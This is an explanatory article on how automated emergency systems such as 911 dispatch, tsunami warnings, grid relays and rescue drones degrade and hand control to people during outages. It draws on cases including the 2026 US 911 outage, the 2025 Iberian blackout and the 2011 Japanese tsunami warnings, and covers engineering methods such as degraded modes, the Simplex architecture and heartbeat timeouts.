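# Graceful degradation and handover to human control in automated crisis systems

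## What automated crisis systems are and what an outage takes from them

An automated crisis system senses, decides, advises or acts in an emergency with little or no human input at each step. Examples include software that helps call centres send ambulances, flood and earthquake warning systems, the protective controls of a power grid, and the robots and drones that search collapsed buildings. Nearly all of them depend on outside resources, such as a network link, a stream of data, mains electricity or a computing service in another city. An outage is a period when a system lacks an outside resource it normally uses. Designers deal with outages in two main ways. Graceful degradation is a planned, staged reduction of function that keeps the most important functions going as resources disappear. Handover is the transfer of control from machine to person, and it is complete only when the person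 is actually in control.

### Emergency, crisis and four examples

SAPEA's *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency and Crisis Management* (2025), a review that European science academies wrote for the European Commission, distinguishes emergencies from crises. An emergency, such as a house fire, is a serious and imminent situation that needs immediate action and is of a kind that recurs often enough for professionals to prepare for it. A crisis, such as a blackout across two countries, exists when people perceive a severe threat to the basic values or functioning of a society or system and have to respond immediately under deep uncertainty. The boundary isn't sharp, and the review uses the words flexibly, but the distinction matters for automation because software can learn from past emergencies of the same kind. SAPEA concludes that AI does best on standard, data-heavy tasks in frequent disasters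 such as floods and wildfires, and is poorly suited to situations that are new or that call for moral trade-offs.

Automated crisis systems include more than AI. A relay that opens a circuit breaker when the voltage passes a limit follows a fixed if–then rule, which SAPEA excludes from its definition of AI. But the relay still acts in an emergency without human approval, and it too can lose its power or its measurements.

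The most familiar of the four examples is computer-aided dispatch, the software that emergency call centres use to log calls, locate callers and assign crews. Washington State's centres answered over 4.5 million calls to 911, the American emergency number, in 2025, or roughly 12,300 a day, according to the Washington State 911 Coordination Office (2026). Some centres are considering more automation because they are short of staff. In Lewis County's *911 Executive Board Meeting Minutes* (2026), the director of a Washington centre that had ten employees and needed at least five more describes an AI product that would redirect non-emergency calls. A centre that automates for this reason will have few spare staff to take over when the automation stops.

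Hazard warning systems turn data from river gauges, seismometers or weather models into alerts. Grid controls keep voltage and frequency within limits and disconnect equipment that operates outside them. Rescue robots and drones work where people cannot safely go, under remote control, autonomously, or with a mix of both.

### The loop, and where it can break

All four run the same loop. The system collects data about the world, estimates the situation from it, decides what to do, acts, and reports the result, which becomes the starting point for the next round. The table shows what each step typically needs.

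| | Sense | Estimate | Decide | Act | Report back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dispatch | Call and phone position arrive (link) | Service matches position to a place and a call centre (remote computing, map data) | Software proposes a crew (data on crew positions) | Crew receives the job (link) | Crew sends its status (link) |
| Hazard warning | Gauges and seismometers measure (power, link) | Model forecasts the hazard (data, often remote computing) | Threshold or duty officer triggers an alert (data) | Phones and sirens carry it (link, power) | New readings arrive (link) |
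| Grid control | Instruments measure voltage and frequency (stored power) | Relay computes on site; control centre computes for the whole grid (link, data) | Relay or control room chooses (data; a link for the control room) | Breakers open, generators adjust (stored power; a link for remote commands) | Measurements return to the control room (link) |
| Robot or drone | Cameras and laser scanners (battery) | Map and own position (on-board or remote computing) | On-board planner or distant operator (link for the operator) | Motors (battery) | Video and position (link) |

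Machines that do similar work can differ greatly in how much of the measuring, deciding and acting happens on site. A relay in a substation does all three within a few metres of cable, so a failed link to the control centre barely affects it, though operators at the centre can no longer see what is happening at the substation.

American emergency calling has moved away from the relay's pattern. In its report on a 911 outage in April 2014, the US communications regulator (FCC) said that older networks mostly controlled calls from a switch close to the customers, whereas internet-based networks rely increasingly on distant sites. The newer networks can carry more, including video, but estimating a caller's location now depends on a long stretch of cable and a data centre run by someone else.

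### Five kinds of loss

"The system is down" can describe at least five different conditions. Suppose a river gauge normally sends a water-level reading to a flood-warning centre every five minutes.

Losing the link stops all readings from the gauge and all commands to it, while a slow link delivers them late. A ten-second delay hardly matters for a gauge. But if a drone flies at 10 metres a second with a one-second delay each way, the operator sees a place 10 metres behind the drone, and a command sent immediately takes effect 20 metres past that place.

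Missing data is a narrower loss because the link works and messages arrive, but a field that should hold a value is empty. Stale data is an out-of-date value that is still displayed. *Outage Information* (2026), Rutgers University's log for a coastal radar that measures surface currents, gives an example from 30 April 2026, when an automatic entry declared an outage because the newest files were more than 12 hours old. In a current of half a metre per second, a drifting object travels about 21 kilometres in 12 hours, so a limit that suits a research archive would be useless to a rescue boat. A later entry describes a hung router that somebody had to restart by hand because its remote power switch was also unreachable.

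Data can be current and complete but still wrong. A gauge jammed by debris can report a steady level while the river rises. A robot can also generate wrong data itself. In an unmapped building, it typically builds a map and works out its own position at the same time, by recognising landmarks it has seen before. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, point out that if the robot matches a new feature to the wrong landmark, both the map and the position can drift catastrophically. They add that an attacker can deliberately mislead a machine's perception.

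Stale or wrong values are harder for a person to notice than an empty field or a dead link because they look like normal service, and the rest of the loop keeps using them.

### The outage of 15 June 2026

A single fault can cause several of these losses at once, in different places. On the afternoon of 15 June 2026, emergency calling was disrupted in several American states. Staff in Pierce County, Washington, could see calls coming in but not the callers' locations or details, according to KIRO 7's *911 service restored after Washington experiences statewide outage* (2026). Nearly a dozen counties had trouble at one point. Seattle and its surrounding county seemed unaffected, and the 911 text line kept working.

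In the loop's terms, the call arrived without the location estimate. A call-taker can ask where the caller is, which works if the caller knows, can speak and stays on the line. Whatcom County, further north, gave out an ordinary telephone number for emergencies, and police there said people whose phones were not working properly could report in person at a police or fire office. Service returned at 5:56 p.m., My Bellingham Now reported.

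In July, Iowa's 911 programme manager told the state's 911 council that the cause was a router cable that had failed intermittently at Allerium, a contractor also known as Comtech (Iowa Legislature, *Iowa 911 Communications Council Meeting*, 2026). The cable helped to locate callers and determine which centre should receive each call. After finding the fault, Allerium sent all traffic through its Seattle data centre. The fault very probably caused the blank fields in Pierce County too, because Washington had authorised the same company to handle its move to internet-based 911 (Washington Military Department, 2025).

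In Iowa the fault mainly delayed calls. The state received 1,135 calls from 592 callers during the impairment, nearly two per person, and 677 of the calls (60%) ended because the caller hung up while waiting for a connection. Delays add work because people who give up dial again, and each abandoned call may still be from someone in trouble. In one Iowa county the disruption lasted about half an hour and staff called back every missed caller, according to Scott Emergency Communications Center's *Scott County 911 Emergency Lines* (2026). Arizona lost geolocation for an hour and forty minutes, during which perhaps 2,000 calls came in. That number is an estimate from average traffic, and only Pima County reported dropped calls, according to KJZZ (2026).

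An intermittent cable fault left one county able to hear callers but not get their locations, while another county lost calls before anyone answered them. A contingency plan with only one "system down" setting would not have suited either county.

### Why the loss arrives with the crisis

The June outage luckily fell on an ordinary Monday. More often, the event that makes people need help also cuts off the means of giving it. *Emergency Telecommunications Failure*, from the UN's disaster-risk office (UNDRR), gives two likely reasons why emergency communications fail in large disasters: too many people use the network at once, and the disaster cuts the electricity the network needs. The failure can then make early-warning systems malfunction when a second hazard may be on its way. Fortune reported that when fire crossed the Hawaiian island of Maui in August 2023, dispatchers handled more than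 4,500 calls and texts in a day, compared with about 400 normally, while some mobile masts faltered.

Average reliability figures can greatly understate how long a link will be down during a crisis. A link that works 99.9% of the time fails for about 8.8 hours a year. If a district spends ten hours a year in crisis and the failures occur at random, the link will be down for an expected 36 seconds of that time (ten hours times 0.001). But if the storm that causes the crisis also cuts the link for half of those ten hours, the overlap is five hours, 500 times as much. The link can still meet its 99.9% target, because five hours is within the 8.8 hours of failure the target allows.

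The Iberian blackout shows the mechanism across two countries. At 12:33 Central European Summer Time on 28 April 2025, the power systems of continental Spain and Portugal collapsed completely. *28 April 2025 Blackout*, by the European grid operators' association ENTSO-E, attributes the collapse to many interacting factors, including oscillations and gaps in voltage control, which led to fast voltage rises and cascading generator disconnections in Spain. The trade publication Digital Substation reports that Spain lost all 25,638 megawatts of its demand and Portugal all 5,900, and that restoration took 16 hours in Spain and 12 in Portugal.

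The blackout left mobile phone masts running on backup power. In Portugal, their batteries last between two and eight hours, and the most important sites have generators, according to INESC TEC's *The blackout that left millions unreachable across the Iberian Peninsula*. Restoration took twelve hours, so even an eight-hour battery would have run out four hours before it finished, though some districts got power back much earlier.

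Kehoe (2025), in *From Vulnerability to Resilience*, used background signal scans from phones to track the blackout's effect on mobile service. Before the blackout, fewer than 0.1% of Portuguese users had no service. Two hours into it, the share was over 10%, and at the evening peak it was more than a third. Mobile demand surged because home broadband had lost power, while operators were switching off power-hungry 5G equipment to make their batteries last longer. Phones also had urgent uses in Spain, where responders helped more than 35,000 rail passengers, according to a statement by the prime minister (La Moncloa, 2025).

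As a result, Portugal's regulator found, access to 112, the European emergency number, was severely restricted on fixed lines, though it still worked wherever at least one mobile network was available (Lusa, 2025). Fixed and mobile networks both ran on the same grid, so one power failure could disable a network and its apparent backup together (engineers call this a common-cause failure). A year later, recommendations in Portugal included a public alert system independent of the commercial mobile networks (Euronews, 2026).

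None of this was entirely inevitable. Kehoe found that the operator MEO, which had high-capacity, widely distributed batteries, peaked at just over 16% of subscribers without service. DIGI, a newer entrant, passed 90% within four hours and remained severely disrupted for more than a day. Kehoe suspects that part of DIGI's central equipment in Lisbon failed. If so, longer-lasting backup power at its masts would not have been enough to maintain service.

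Spain's government responded with a draft rule. According to Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública's *Óscar López anuncia que el Gobierno obligará a mantener la cobertura móvil* (2026), operators would have to maintain mobile coverage for 75% of the population for four hours during a power cut, a requirement phased in over three years. They would also have to run their national control centres for 24 hours without mains power, and those that connect 112 centres would need alternative channels. Four hours would cover most everyday power cuts but would not have been enough in April 2025, when Portugal's mobile disruption peaked six to eight hours after the power failed. The rule has stalled because the caretaker government that followed the general election is not expected to approve it, according to Revista Ejecutivos' *Las telecos se libran por ahora de instalar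 baterías en las torres* (early December 2026).

### Four ways to place a person

The blackout is also a reason not to always prefer human control. The cascade took about 90 seconds, too fast for a control room to understand, let alone discuss, and heise online's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula* reports that the final investigation listed a lack of automation among the contributing factors. How much a person should do depends on the task and the time available. Sharma and Pursiainen distinguish four arrangements of human and automated control, and expect one infrastructure to use several at once or switch between them. European law requires that people can oversee high-risk AI, but does not forbid full automation. An outage affects each arrangement differently.

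With a human in the loop, the system cannot take a high-impact step until a person approves it. Sharma and Pursiainen recommend this for restoring service after a failure, where a mistake could do serious harm. If the link to the approver fails, the system does not take the step, which is safe only if the step can wait.

With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can interrupt or take over. This arrangement suits steady operation and predictive maintenance. When the link fails, the system may carry on as before, but nobody can stop it, and it has lost the human supervision that was the reason for choosing this arrangement.

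A human-out-of-the-loop system runs without routine intervention, within safety limits its designers set in advance. The standard example is balancing load on a power grid within milliseconds, which people are physically too slow to do. Losing the operators' link has little effect on such a system, but losing a sensor or receiving a wrong reading can seriously disrupt it.

With a human in command, people set the goals, safety limits and conditions for escalation, and the machine works only within them. Sharma and Pursiainen reserve this arrangement for crises and disaster recovery, where someone must be politically and legally accountable for the trade-offs. If the communication link breaks, the machine keeps its stored instructions, but nobody can revise them until the link returns, even if the flood or fire has changed.

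## Graceful degradation and the design of reduced modes

An automated system that loses its communications link or its data needs rules, written in advance, for how much of its job to keep doing. In graceful degradation, these rules define a series of degraded modes, each with stated limits on what the system may still do. For example, a dispatch centre that loses automatic caller location could keep answering every call and sending crews, but stop its software from proposing a crew until a call-taker has confirmed an address.

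### Fault tolerance, redundancy and safe failure

After a fault, a fault-tolerant program traditionally returns to a state from which it meets its original specification in full. Lin, Kulkarni and Jhumka (2017) point out in *Automation of fault-tolerant graceful degradation* that this is sometimes impossible. Graceful degradation, in the strict sense, means that the system then meets a smaller specification chosen in advance. Engineers sometimes use the term more loosely for anything that copes with a failure.

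Systems usually achieve fault tolerance through redundancy, meaning spare parts or routes. If a centre has two routes to its location service and one fails, call-takers notice nothing. This is useful, but it can also hide problems. Johnson's *Degraded Modes of Operations in Software Engineering* describes a failure at Dublin airport, where a faulty network card flooded the air traffic system's local network with spurious messages. The network's recovery mechanisms masked the symptoms, so engineers struggled to find the faulty card. Meanwhile, controllers lost the identity and type of aircraft on their radar screens, and the centre had to restrict traffic.

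A fail-safe system is designed to enter a harmless state after a failure, often by stopping, whereas a fail-operational system is designed to keep performing its essential function. Stopping suits a lift or a factory press, but not a tsunami warning centre, because people on the coast will take silence to mean that no wave is coming. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of machines that act in the physical world, notes that an immediate stop can also be hazardous when a robot is balancing or carrying a load. The robot's minimal risk condition, the least dangerous stable state it can reach, therefore depends on its task.

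### Weaker promises under weaker assumptions

*Specifying graceful degradation* (Herlihy and Wing, 1991) formalizes the idea of a smaller specification. It defines a set of constraints, which are conditions that hold in normal operation, and assigns a specification to each combination of them. The more constraints hold, the stricter the specification. While a program can satisfy all of them, it must behave in the preferred way. When a change in its environment breaks some, it may also behave in certain ways that its designers dislike but have agreed to tolerate. Herlihy and Wing call this structure a relaxation lattice and apply it to site crashes, network failures, timing errors and security breaches.

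*Eventually Linearizable Shared Objects* (Serafini, Dobre and colleagues, 2010) uses the example of a shared queue that assigns taxi requests to cabs. During a fault, several cabs may answer the same call if that keeps the service running, but this duplication should not happen otherwise.

Suppose three ambulance control rooms each keep a copy of the list of waiting jobs, and a free crew should take the most urgent job that no other crew has taken. The room assigning the job must know of every job that callers have reported (constraint A) and every job that the other rooms have already assigned (constraint B).

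If A and B both hold, one crew goes to the most urgent job. If only A holds, no urgent call is overlooked, but two crews may arrive at the same address. If only B holds, crews never duplicate each other's work, but a stroke patient may wait behind a sprained ankle because the dispatchers haven't heard about the stroke. If neither holds, both errors are possible, though crews still go only to jobs that somebody reported. Neither of the two middle cases is inherently better than the other, so the four cases form a lattice rather than a single ranking, and somebody has to decide which error is worse. Most ambulance services would presumably accept a wasted journey to avoid an overlooked stroke, and so would spend their money on protecting A.

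The constraints depend on how many copies a room writes and reads. If a room writes each new job to at least two of the three copies, and reads two copies before assigning a crew, then at least one copy it reads contains the newest job, because two plus two is more than three. A room cut off by a flood can read only its own copy, which may not contain the newest job. Under the strict specification, the isolated room would have to stop sending ambulances. Serafini and colleagues call this blocking and consider it often unacceptable in practice.

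They also found that adding a tolerant mode makes it harder to guarantee that strict operations finish. Suppose a system offers relaxed operations, which finish however many machines crash, alongside strict operations, which must never conflict. To guarantee that the strict operations finish too, the system needs a better failure detector, the component that reports which machines have crashed, than it would need if it offered only strict operations.

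### What a degraded mode is worth

A specification sets out what a mode permits, but not how often the system will be in that mode or how useful it will be there. Meyer (1992), in *Performability*, traces an answer back to the 1970s, when NASA commissioned aircraft control computers that would drop their least critical tasks first as faults reduced their computing power. Performance analysis assumed that nothing had failed, and reliability analysis counted only whether the service was acceptable, so neither suited a computer that kept flying the aircraft with half its tasks switched off.

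Meyer's measure, performability, is the probability distribution of a system's output Y over some period. For any range of outputs B, Perf(B) = P(Y ∈ B), the probability that the output falls in that range. People often reduce the distribution to a single number, the expected output E[Y] = Σ pᵢyᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability of mode i and yᵢ is its output.

Take a dispatch centre with four modes, and let Y be its output at a randomly chosen moment. The probabilities below are illustrative.

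| Mode | Output | Probability, ordinary year | Probability, crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full service | 1 | 0.990 | 0.60 |
| No automatic location | 0.7 | 0.006 | 0.25 |
| Voice and paper | 0.3 | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| No service | 0 | 0.001 | 0.05 |
| Expected output | | 0.995 | 0.805 |

The sum is 0.990 + 0.0042 + 0.0009 + 0 = 0.9951 for the ordinary year and 0.60 + 0.175 + 0.03 + 0 = 0.805 for the crisis.

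If the district spends ten hours of the year in crisis, including them lowers the yearly average from 0.9951 to 0.9949, a change nobody reading an annual report would notice. But during those hours the centre is 50 times as likely as usual to be without any service, and the chance that its output is at least 0.7 drops from 99.6% to 85%.

The yearly average also makes degraded modes look like a poor investment. Without the two middle modes, every loss would cut the centre's output straight to zero. Its expected output would fall by only half a percentage point in an ordinary year, to 0.990, but by more than 20 points in the crisis, to 0.60. A buyer who compares two products by their yearly figures could easily decide that the staged design isn't worth the extra training.

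Even the crisis average can mislead, because it doesn't show how long a centre is silent. A centre that works perfectly 80.5% of the time and is down for the rest also scores 0.805, but over ten hours it would be silent for almost two hours, compared with half an hour for the centre in the table. This is a good reason to keep Meyer's whole distribution rather than just its mean.

Delays can outlast the fault as well. Meyer cites early work on queues in which congestion from a breakdown persisted well after the repair. Suppose a centre receives 60 calls an hour and can handle 80 at full service. After one hour at 0.3 of full service, it has handled 24 calls and has 36 waiting. Once full service returns, it clears only 20 more calls an hour than arrive, so the backlog takes another hour and 48 minutes to disappear, assuming that nobody gives up, but the table would count only the hour of reduced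 service.

The outputs, 0.7 and 0.3, are partly value judgements. In 1976 Meyer's group decided to separate how well a system performs from what that performance is worth to its users. A centre that handles 30% of its calls is worth far more than 0.3 if those calls are the cardiac arrests. Perhaps for such reasons, designers were slow to adopt the measure. In a 1995 abstract reproduced in ResiliNetsWiki's *Performability*, Meyer conceded that computer system designers did not yet appreciate its usefulness to any great extent.

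### Building the modes

Designers usually begin by ranking the system's functions. For a dispatch centre, the order might be answering calls, locating the caller, sending a crew, tracking crews, and keeping statistics. Designers then list what each function needs and look for needs that several functions share, as Portugal's fixed and mobile networks both depended on the power grid. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* also mentions software and calibration, which can be shared too but are less visible than power.

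Five resources that can each be up or down give 32 combinations. Staff can't learn 32 procedures for conditions they may meet once in a career, so designers group the combinations into a few modes and give each an entry condition and limits. The modes for the centre above might look like this.

| Mode | Entry condition | What continues | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full service | All checks pass | Everything | Dispatchers can overrule any crew the software proposes |
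| No automatic location | Three calls in a row arrive without a position | Answering, crew proposals, radio | No proposal until a call-taker confirms the address |
| Voice and paper | Dispatch software is unavailable for two minutes | Answering, sending crews to life-threatening calls | Other callers get a different number |
| No service | Calls can't reach the centre | A neighbouring centre answers | Local staff send crews only when the neighbour asks |

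The limits have to cover demand as well as the software. Suppose a centre has ten call-takers, of whom eight are busy on average with three-minute calls. If the reduced mode makes them ask for an address, adding a minute to each call, the same calls need 10.7 call-takers and the queue grows for as long as the mode lasts. A mode that looks only slightly worse is then unworkable unless the centre also sheds some calls or borrows staff.

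The conditions for returning to a higher mode need as much care as the conditions for leaving it. If a cable repeatedly works for two minutes and then fails for one, a system that changes mode at every failure and recovery will change 40 times an hour, and staff will not know which rules apply. Designers prevent this by making it harder to return than to leave. The centre might drop to a lower mode after 30 seconds without the link, but go back only after ten minutes of unbroken service. With the faulty cable, it would drop once and stay in the lower mode until somebody fixed the cable. The drawback is that an isolated one-minute fault now causes about ten and a half minutes of reduced service. That is probably acceptable where each change forces people to alter how they work, but probably not where two machines swap over without anyone noticing.

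### A simple controller behind a complex one

In many automated systems, the most complex component is also the most likely to malfunction. The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed in the 1990s, lets designers use such a component without trusting it. A complex controller normally runs the machine, while a simple controller that engineers have checked thoroughly stands by. A decision module monitors the machine's state and switches to the simple controller before it is too late for that controller to keep the machine safe.

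Timing the switch is the difficult part. For example, a search drone might be flying towards a wall at 10 metres a second, with a simple controller that can only brake, at 5 metres per second squared. Stopping takes v²/2a = 100/10 = 10 metres. If the brakes respond after 0.2 seconds, the drone covers another 2 metres, so control must change hands at least 12 metres from the wall. The decision module checks the distance ten times a second, and the drone moves a metre between checks. The module therefore has to switch at any check where the distance is less than 13 metres, because by the next check it may be less than 12.

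This calculation does not depend on how the complex controller works. Even if it is a neural network that nobody understands, the engineers need to verify only the braking controller and the decision module. But if both controllers use the same rangefinder and it reads 30 metres when the wall is 11 metres away, the switch comes too late. The method also assumes that a simple safe action exists. For a drone in open air, that action may be hovering or braking. Dispatch software that uses a learned model to choose crews might fall back on sending the nearest free crew, but the point at which a bad choice becomes unrecoverable is much harder to define.

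Airbus's fly-by-wire airliners, from the A320 onwards, degrade in steps that give the pilot more direct control. Computers turn the pilot's sidestick movements into movements of the control surfaces according to a set of rules called a control law. Under normal law, the pilot uses the stick to request a manoeuvre and the computers carry it out within limits. On the A320, these limits include a maximum bank of 67 degrees, and they prevent the pilot from stalling the aircraft. After certain failures, the computers change to alternate law, in which the aircraft handles much as before but loses most of these protections, including the firm one against stalling. In direct law, the surfaces move in proportion to the stick.

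Airbus flight computers drop the protections because they calculate them from measurements such as airspeed. A computer with a false airspeed could push the nose down to prevent a stall that isn't happening. Removing the protections is therefore reasonable, but it leaves pilots with less help just when something else has gone wrong, as the crew of Air France 447 found in 2009. After some failures, the aircraft also stays in alternate law until it lands, even if the sensors recover, which prevents it from flickering between modes.

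### Proving that the modes behave

Modes and the transitions between them form a state machine, which software can check exhaustively. *Improving Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* (Aniculaesei, Aslam and colleagues, 2025) applies this to a self-driving parcel van with four modes: full autonomy, limited autonomy supervised by a remote operator, remote manual driving, and emergency stop. The team wrote the switching logic in a language suited to model checking, in which a program searches every reachable state for one that breaks a stated rule and, if it finds one, returns the steps that led there. A qualified code generator then turns the same model into the program that runs on the van, which removes one common source of error.

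An onboard monitor triggers the changes. It calculates a safe zone in front of the van and counts the laser-scanner points inside it, treating too many as an obstacle. It also measures the sharpness of the camera image, which falls if leaves cover the lens or the light is poor. Either problem causes an emergency stop, and a remote operator then decides what to do. If a dustbin is blocking part of the road, the operator can select limited autonomy, which shortens the required safety distance so that the van can squeeze past while the operator watches. Afterwards the van sends a request to return to full autonomy, which the operator has to confirm. If leaves are covering the camera, someone has to go to the van and wipe it clean.

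The van drops from full autonomy straight to a stop, which is less gradual than "graceful" suggests. It regains autonomy in stages, and a person chooses each one. Aniculaesei and colleagues leave the handling of less critical failures to future work. Limited autonomy is in one respect riskier than full autonomy, because it lets the van get closer to obstacles and relies on the operator's attention to compensate.

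The proof that the van stays safe during a transfer of control holds only if delays between van and operator, and between the van's own sensors and software, are negligible, an assumption that matters a great deal in a crisis. The design assumes a fast network along the road. Without one, the van can't use either mode that shares or transfers driving, and once stopped, it can't get the confirmation it needs to start again. The method deals with the loss of some of the van's abilities while the link works, rather than the loss of the link itself.

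The physical tests were modest, using a one-eighth-scale model car and then a full-sized one on a test track. In the track tests, the car drove at a static object at 5 to 20 metres a second, and the system requested an emergency stop "1 m before impact". If braking began there, the car could not have stopped in time, since hard braking at 8 metres per second squared takes about 1.6 metres from 5 metres a second and 25 metres from 20. The phrase may instead mean that the car stopped with a metre to spare. Either way, a model checker can prove that the van enters emergency stop whenever the monitor requests it, but whether the request comes early enough depends on braking distances and sensor noise.

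*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence*, a survey that SparkLab and several universities published in July 2026, argues more generally that components verified individually can still form an untrustworthy system if their assumptions conflict. It proposes grading machines from T0 to T5 by the strength of the evidence for a specific claim about a specific configuration, task and environment. Under that approach, a proof that assumed a fast network would be weak evidence about the same van after a storm had brought down the masts.

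### Japan's tsunami warnings in 2011

The hardest case for any of these designs is a system that cannot detect that it is in the wrong mode. At 14:46 on 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck off north-eastern Japan. The Japan Meteorological Agency's warning system matched an early estimate of the earthquake's position and magnitude to a database of more than 100,000 simulated tsunamis and issued a first warning in about three minutes, as designed. The warning predicted waves of 3 metres for Iwate and Fukushima prefectures and 6 metres for Miyagi, according to *Japan revises tsunami warnings to drive home urgency*, a newspaper report from that August. The wave that came ashore was more than 10 metres high.

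The agency's first magnitude estimate was 7.9. Each whole step on the logarithmic scale means roughly 30 times as much energy, so an earthquake of 9.0 releases about 45 times as much as one of 7.9. Two separate failures caused the error and the delay in correcting it. The quick method of estimating magnitude levels off for very large earthquakes, because the waves it measures hardly grow any further as the rupture gets longer. *March 11 quake overwhelmed agency's measurement tools*, another press report, says the disaster confirmed that the method can't accurately size an earthquake above magnitude 8. The agency had a second system, with seismometers built for the slow waves that do keep growing, but the shaking overwhelmed all but the distant ones. This was a common-cause failure, because the quick method and its backup were technically different but both failed due to the size of the earthquake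 they existed to measure.

According to the Japan Meteorological Agency's *Lessons learned from the tsunami disaster* (2013), a correction came after about 28 minutes, once an offshore GPS buoy had detected the wave. By then, power cuts kept the update from reaching many people on the coast.

Cyranoski reports in *Japan's Tsunami Warning System Drops Wave-Height Estimates* that Akira Nagai, the official in charge of the agency's earthquake and tsunami observations, later acknowledged that the forecast "led to a slow evacuation". Someone behind a five-metre sea wall who hears "three metres" has a reason to stay. But the forecast was probably not the only cause. Risk Frontiers, a company that analyses disaster risk, also points to people's physical ability to evacuate, since many of the victims were over 65.

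*Tsunami Warning Improvement*, by Ozaki, Nagaoka and colleagues, describes the reformed system that the Japan Meteorological Agency began operating in March 2013. The agency still can't precisely determine the magnitude of the largest earthquakes within three minutes, but it has methods that quickly flag a possible underestimate. When they do, the first warning assumes the largest earthquake that experts expect in that area, and describes the wave height in words such as "huge" rather than in metres. The agency gives heights in metres again once it has a reliable magnitude.

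This reform is a degraded mode in the strict sense, and it fits Herlihy and Wing's scheme well. The agency promises a height while the magnitude estimate is reliable. Otherwise it makes a weaker promise that it can keep. It leaves out the precise height, which was the least trustworthy part of the message, and still tells people that the danger is extreme and they should leave.

Opinions differ on how useful the numbers were. Some experts argued after the disaster that figures do little to create urgency because people interpret them differently. But an official choosing between a four-storey shelter and a hill two kilometres away could use an accurate height estimate. Assuming the worst also makes some warnings far too high, and people who have fled from several small waves may be slower to leave next time. The agency's compromise of issuing words first and figures later seems sensible for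 a wave that can arrive within half an hour. It works only if the system flags possible underestimates, since otherwise it would again issue a figure with no sign that it might be too low.

### Surprises outside the plan

The 2011 earthquake was larger than the warning system's designers had allowed for, and no list of modes will cover every such event. When one occurs, a system needs graceful extensibility, which *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* (Woods, 2018) defines as the ability to extend a system's capacity to adapt when surprises challenge its boundaries. Its opposite is brittleness, a sudden collapse of performance just past the edge of what the system can handle. Unlike graceful degradation, which reduces function according to a plan, graceful extensibility stretches function with new resources, roles and priorities. Woods's example is an emergency department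 after a mass-casualty event, where staff change how they work to take in far more patients than usual.

In this theory, the warning sign is saturation, the point at which current demands have used up a system's room for manoeuvre. The centre with eight of its ten call-takers busy looks efficient, but it can become saturated if each call takes a minute longer. Woods describes three ways a system then breaks down. It can run out of responses as problems cascade. Its groups can work at cross-purposes, each meeting its own goals but making the others' work harder. Or it can stick to an approach that has stopped working, as NASA did before the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, when it discounted evidence that the shuttle was operating outside its limits.

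Woods argues that staff quietly fill the gaps in most systems, so the people responsible for those systems don't realize how brittle they are. Woods adds that managers who don't see this work cut the spare capacity it depends on. Johnson considers such improvisation a hazard, arguing that staff who struggle to maintain service after a failure invent workarounds that no risk assessment covers and that may break safety requirements.

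One of Johnson's cases shows how quickly this can happen. At 14:25 an alarm reported a fault in the power supply to an air traffic control centre. A technician found the equipment running on a battery with 13 minutes left, went back to the power station to tell the supervisor, and tried to call the head of department, who couldn't be reached. By 14:32 the battery had six minutes left. The technician mistakenly switched the supply, feeding the generator's unstabilised voltage straight to the control room. Within minutes three-quarters of the radar displays and half of the flight data displays had failed.

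The two views can be reconciled. Woods's emergency departments have experienced staff, who can call in colleagues and postpone other work, whereas the technician had six minutes and nobody to ask. Improvisation needs time and spare capacity, and a planned mode can provide some of both, for example by cutting traffic as soon as the centre is running on batteries. In this case, the centre did not cut traffic until 14:45, when the supervisor closed the airspace ten minutes after the screens had begun to fail.

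## Detecting that a link or data source has failed

A degraded mode is useless if the system can't detect when to enter it. The dispatch centre in the previous section changes mode after three calls in a row arrive without a position, which works because software can count blank fields. Many losses can't be counted this way, because a silent link may be broken or may have nothing to report, and a jammed gauge gives the same constant reading as a working gauge on a steady river. Designers therefore add signals and checks solely to show whether the rest of the system is working.

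### Heartbeats and timeouts

A heartbeat is a short message that a device sends at fixed intervals, even when it has nothing else to send. If no message arrives for a set period, called the timeout, the receiver treats the link as failed.

Unless the network guarantees a maximum delay, silence alone can't prove that a link or data source has failed, because a message that hasn't arrived after ten seconds may still arrive in the eleventh. If the system asks the device to reply, a missing reply isn't proof either, because it may also just be late. The two ends can also reach different conclusions. An operator who still receives a drone's video may think the link is working, even though commands no longer reach the drone.

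A shorter timeout therefore detects failures sooner but causes more false alarms. Suppose a drone sends one heartbeat a second and the network loses 10% of them at random. If three misses in a row count as a failure, a false alarm begins whenever one heartbeat arrives and the next three don't. The chance of that at any given second is 0.9 × 0.1³, or 0.0009, which gives about 78 false alarms over the 86,400 seconds in a day. Waiting for six misses cuts this to about one in 13 days, but it delays detection of a real failure by three seconds, during which a drone flying at 10 metres a second covers another 30 metres.

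These figures assume that losses are independent, which is rarely true in a crisis. A single cause, such as a congested mast or a building between the drone and its operator, blocks several messages in a row. Suppose the network still loses 10% of heartbeats overall, but after each loss the next heartbeat has a 70% chance of being lost too.

| Rule | False alarms, independent losses | False alarms, losses in bursts |
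|---|---|---|
| Three misses | 78 a day | 1,270 a day |
| Six misses | One in 13 days | 436 a day |

With bursts like these, the receiver would have to wait for 30 missed heartbeats to get down to one false alarm in 12 days, and by then the drone would have flown 300 metres. Sending heartbeats more often hardly helps, because even at two a second, a three-second burst would block all six heartbeats sent in that time.

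Some detectors report a level of suspicion that rises as the silence lengthens, rather than using a single cut-off. A drone could slow down after three seconds of silence, which does little harm if the alarm is false, and take more drastic action only if the silence continues.

### Checking the data itself

A heartbeat shows that a device can send messages, but its readings may still be old or wrong. A time stamp lets the receiver calculate a reading's age and reject it if it is older than a set limit. For the age to be correct, the stamp has to record when the instrument took the measurement, and the clocks at both ends have to agree. If the transmitter stamps the time of sending instead, a value that stopped updating hours ago will still look new.

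Plausibility checks compare a value with what is physically possible, with its own recent history, or with other instruments. A flood centre might question a gauge that shows a rise of three metres in five minutes, or one whose reading hasn't changed by even a millimetre in six hours. Comparing two adjacent gauges can show that they disagree but not which one is wrong, while three allow a majority vote. Without any comparison, software can act on a single bad reading, as it did on the Boeing 737 MAX.

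The limits for these checks usually come from past experience, and a disaster can exceed them. A filter that discards river levels that look impossible may discard the first true reading of a record flood. Comparing instruments doesn't help if the event disables them together, as the 2011 earthquake did when it exceeded the range of most of Japan's slow-wave seismometers.

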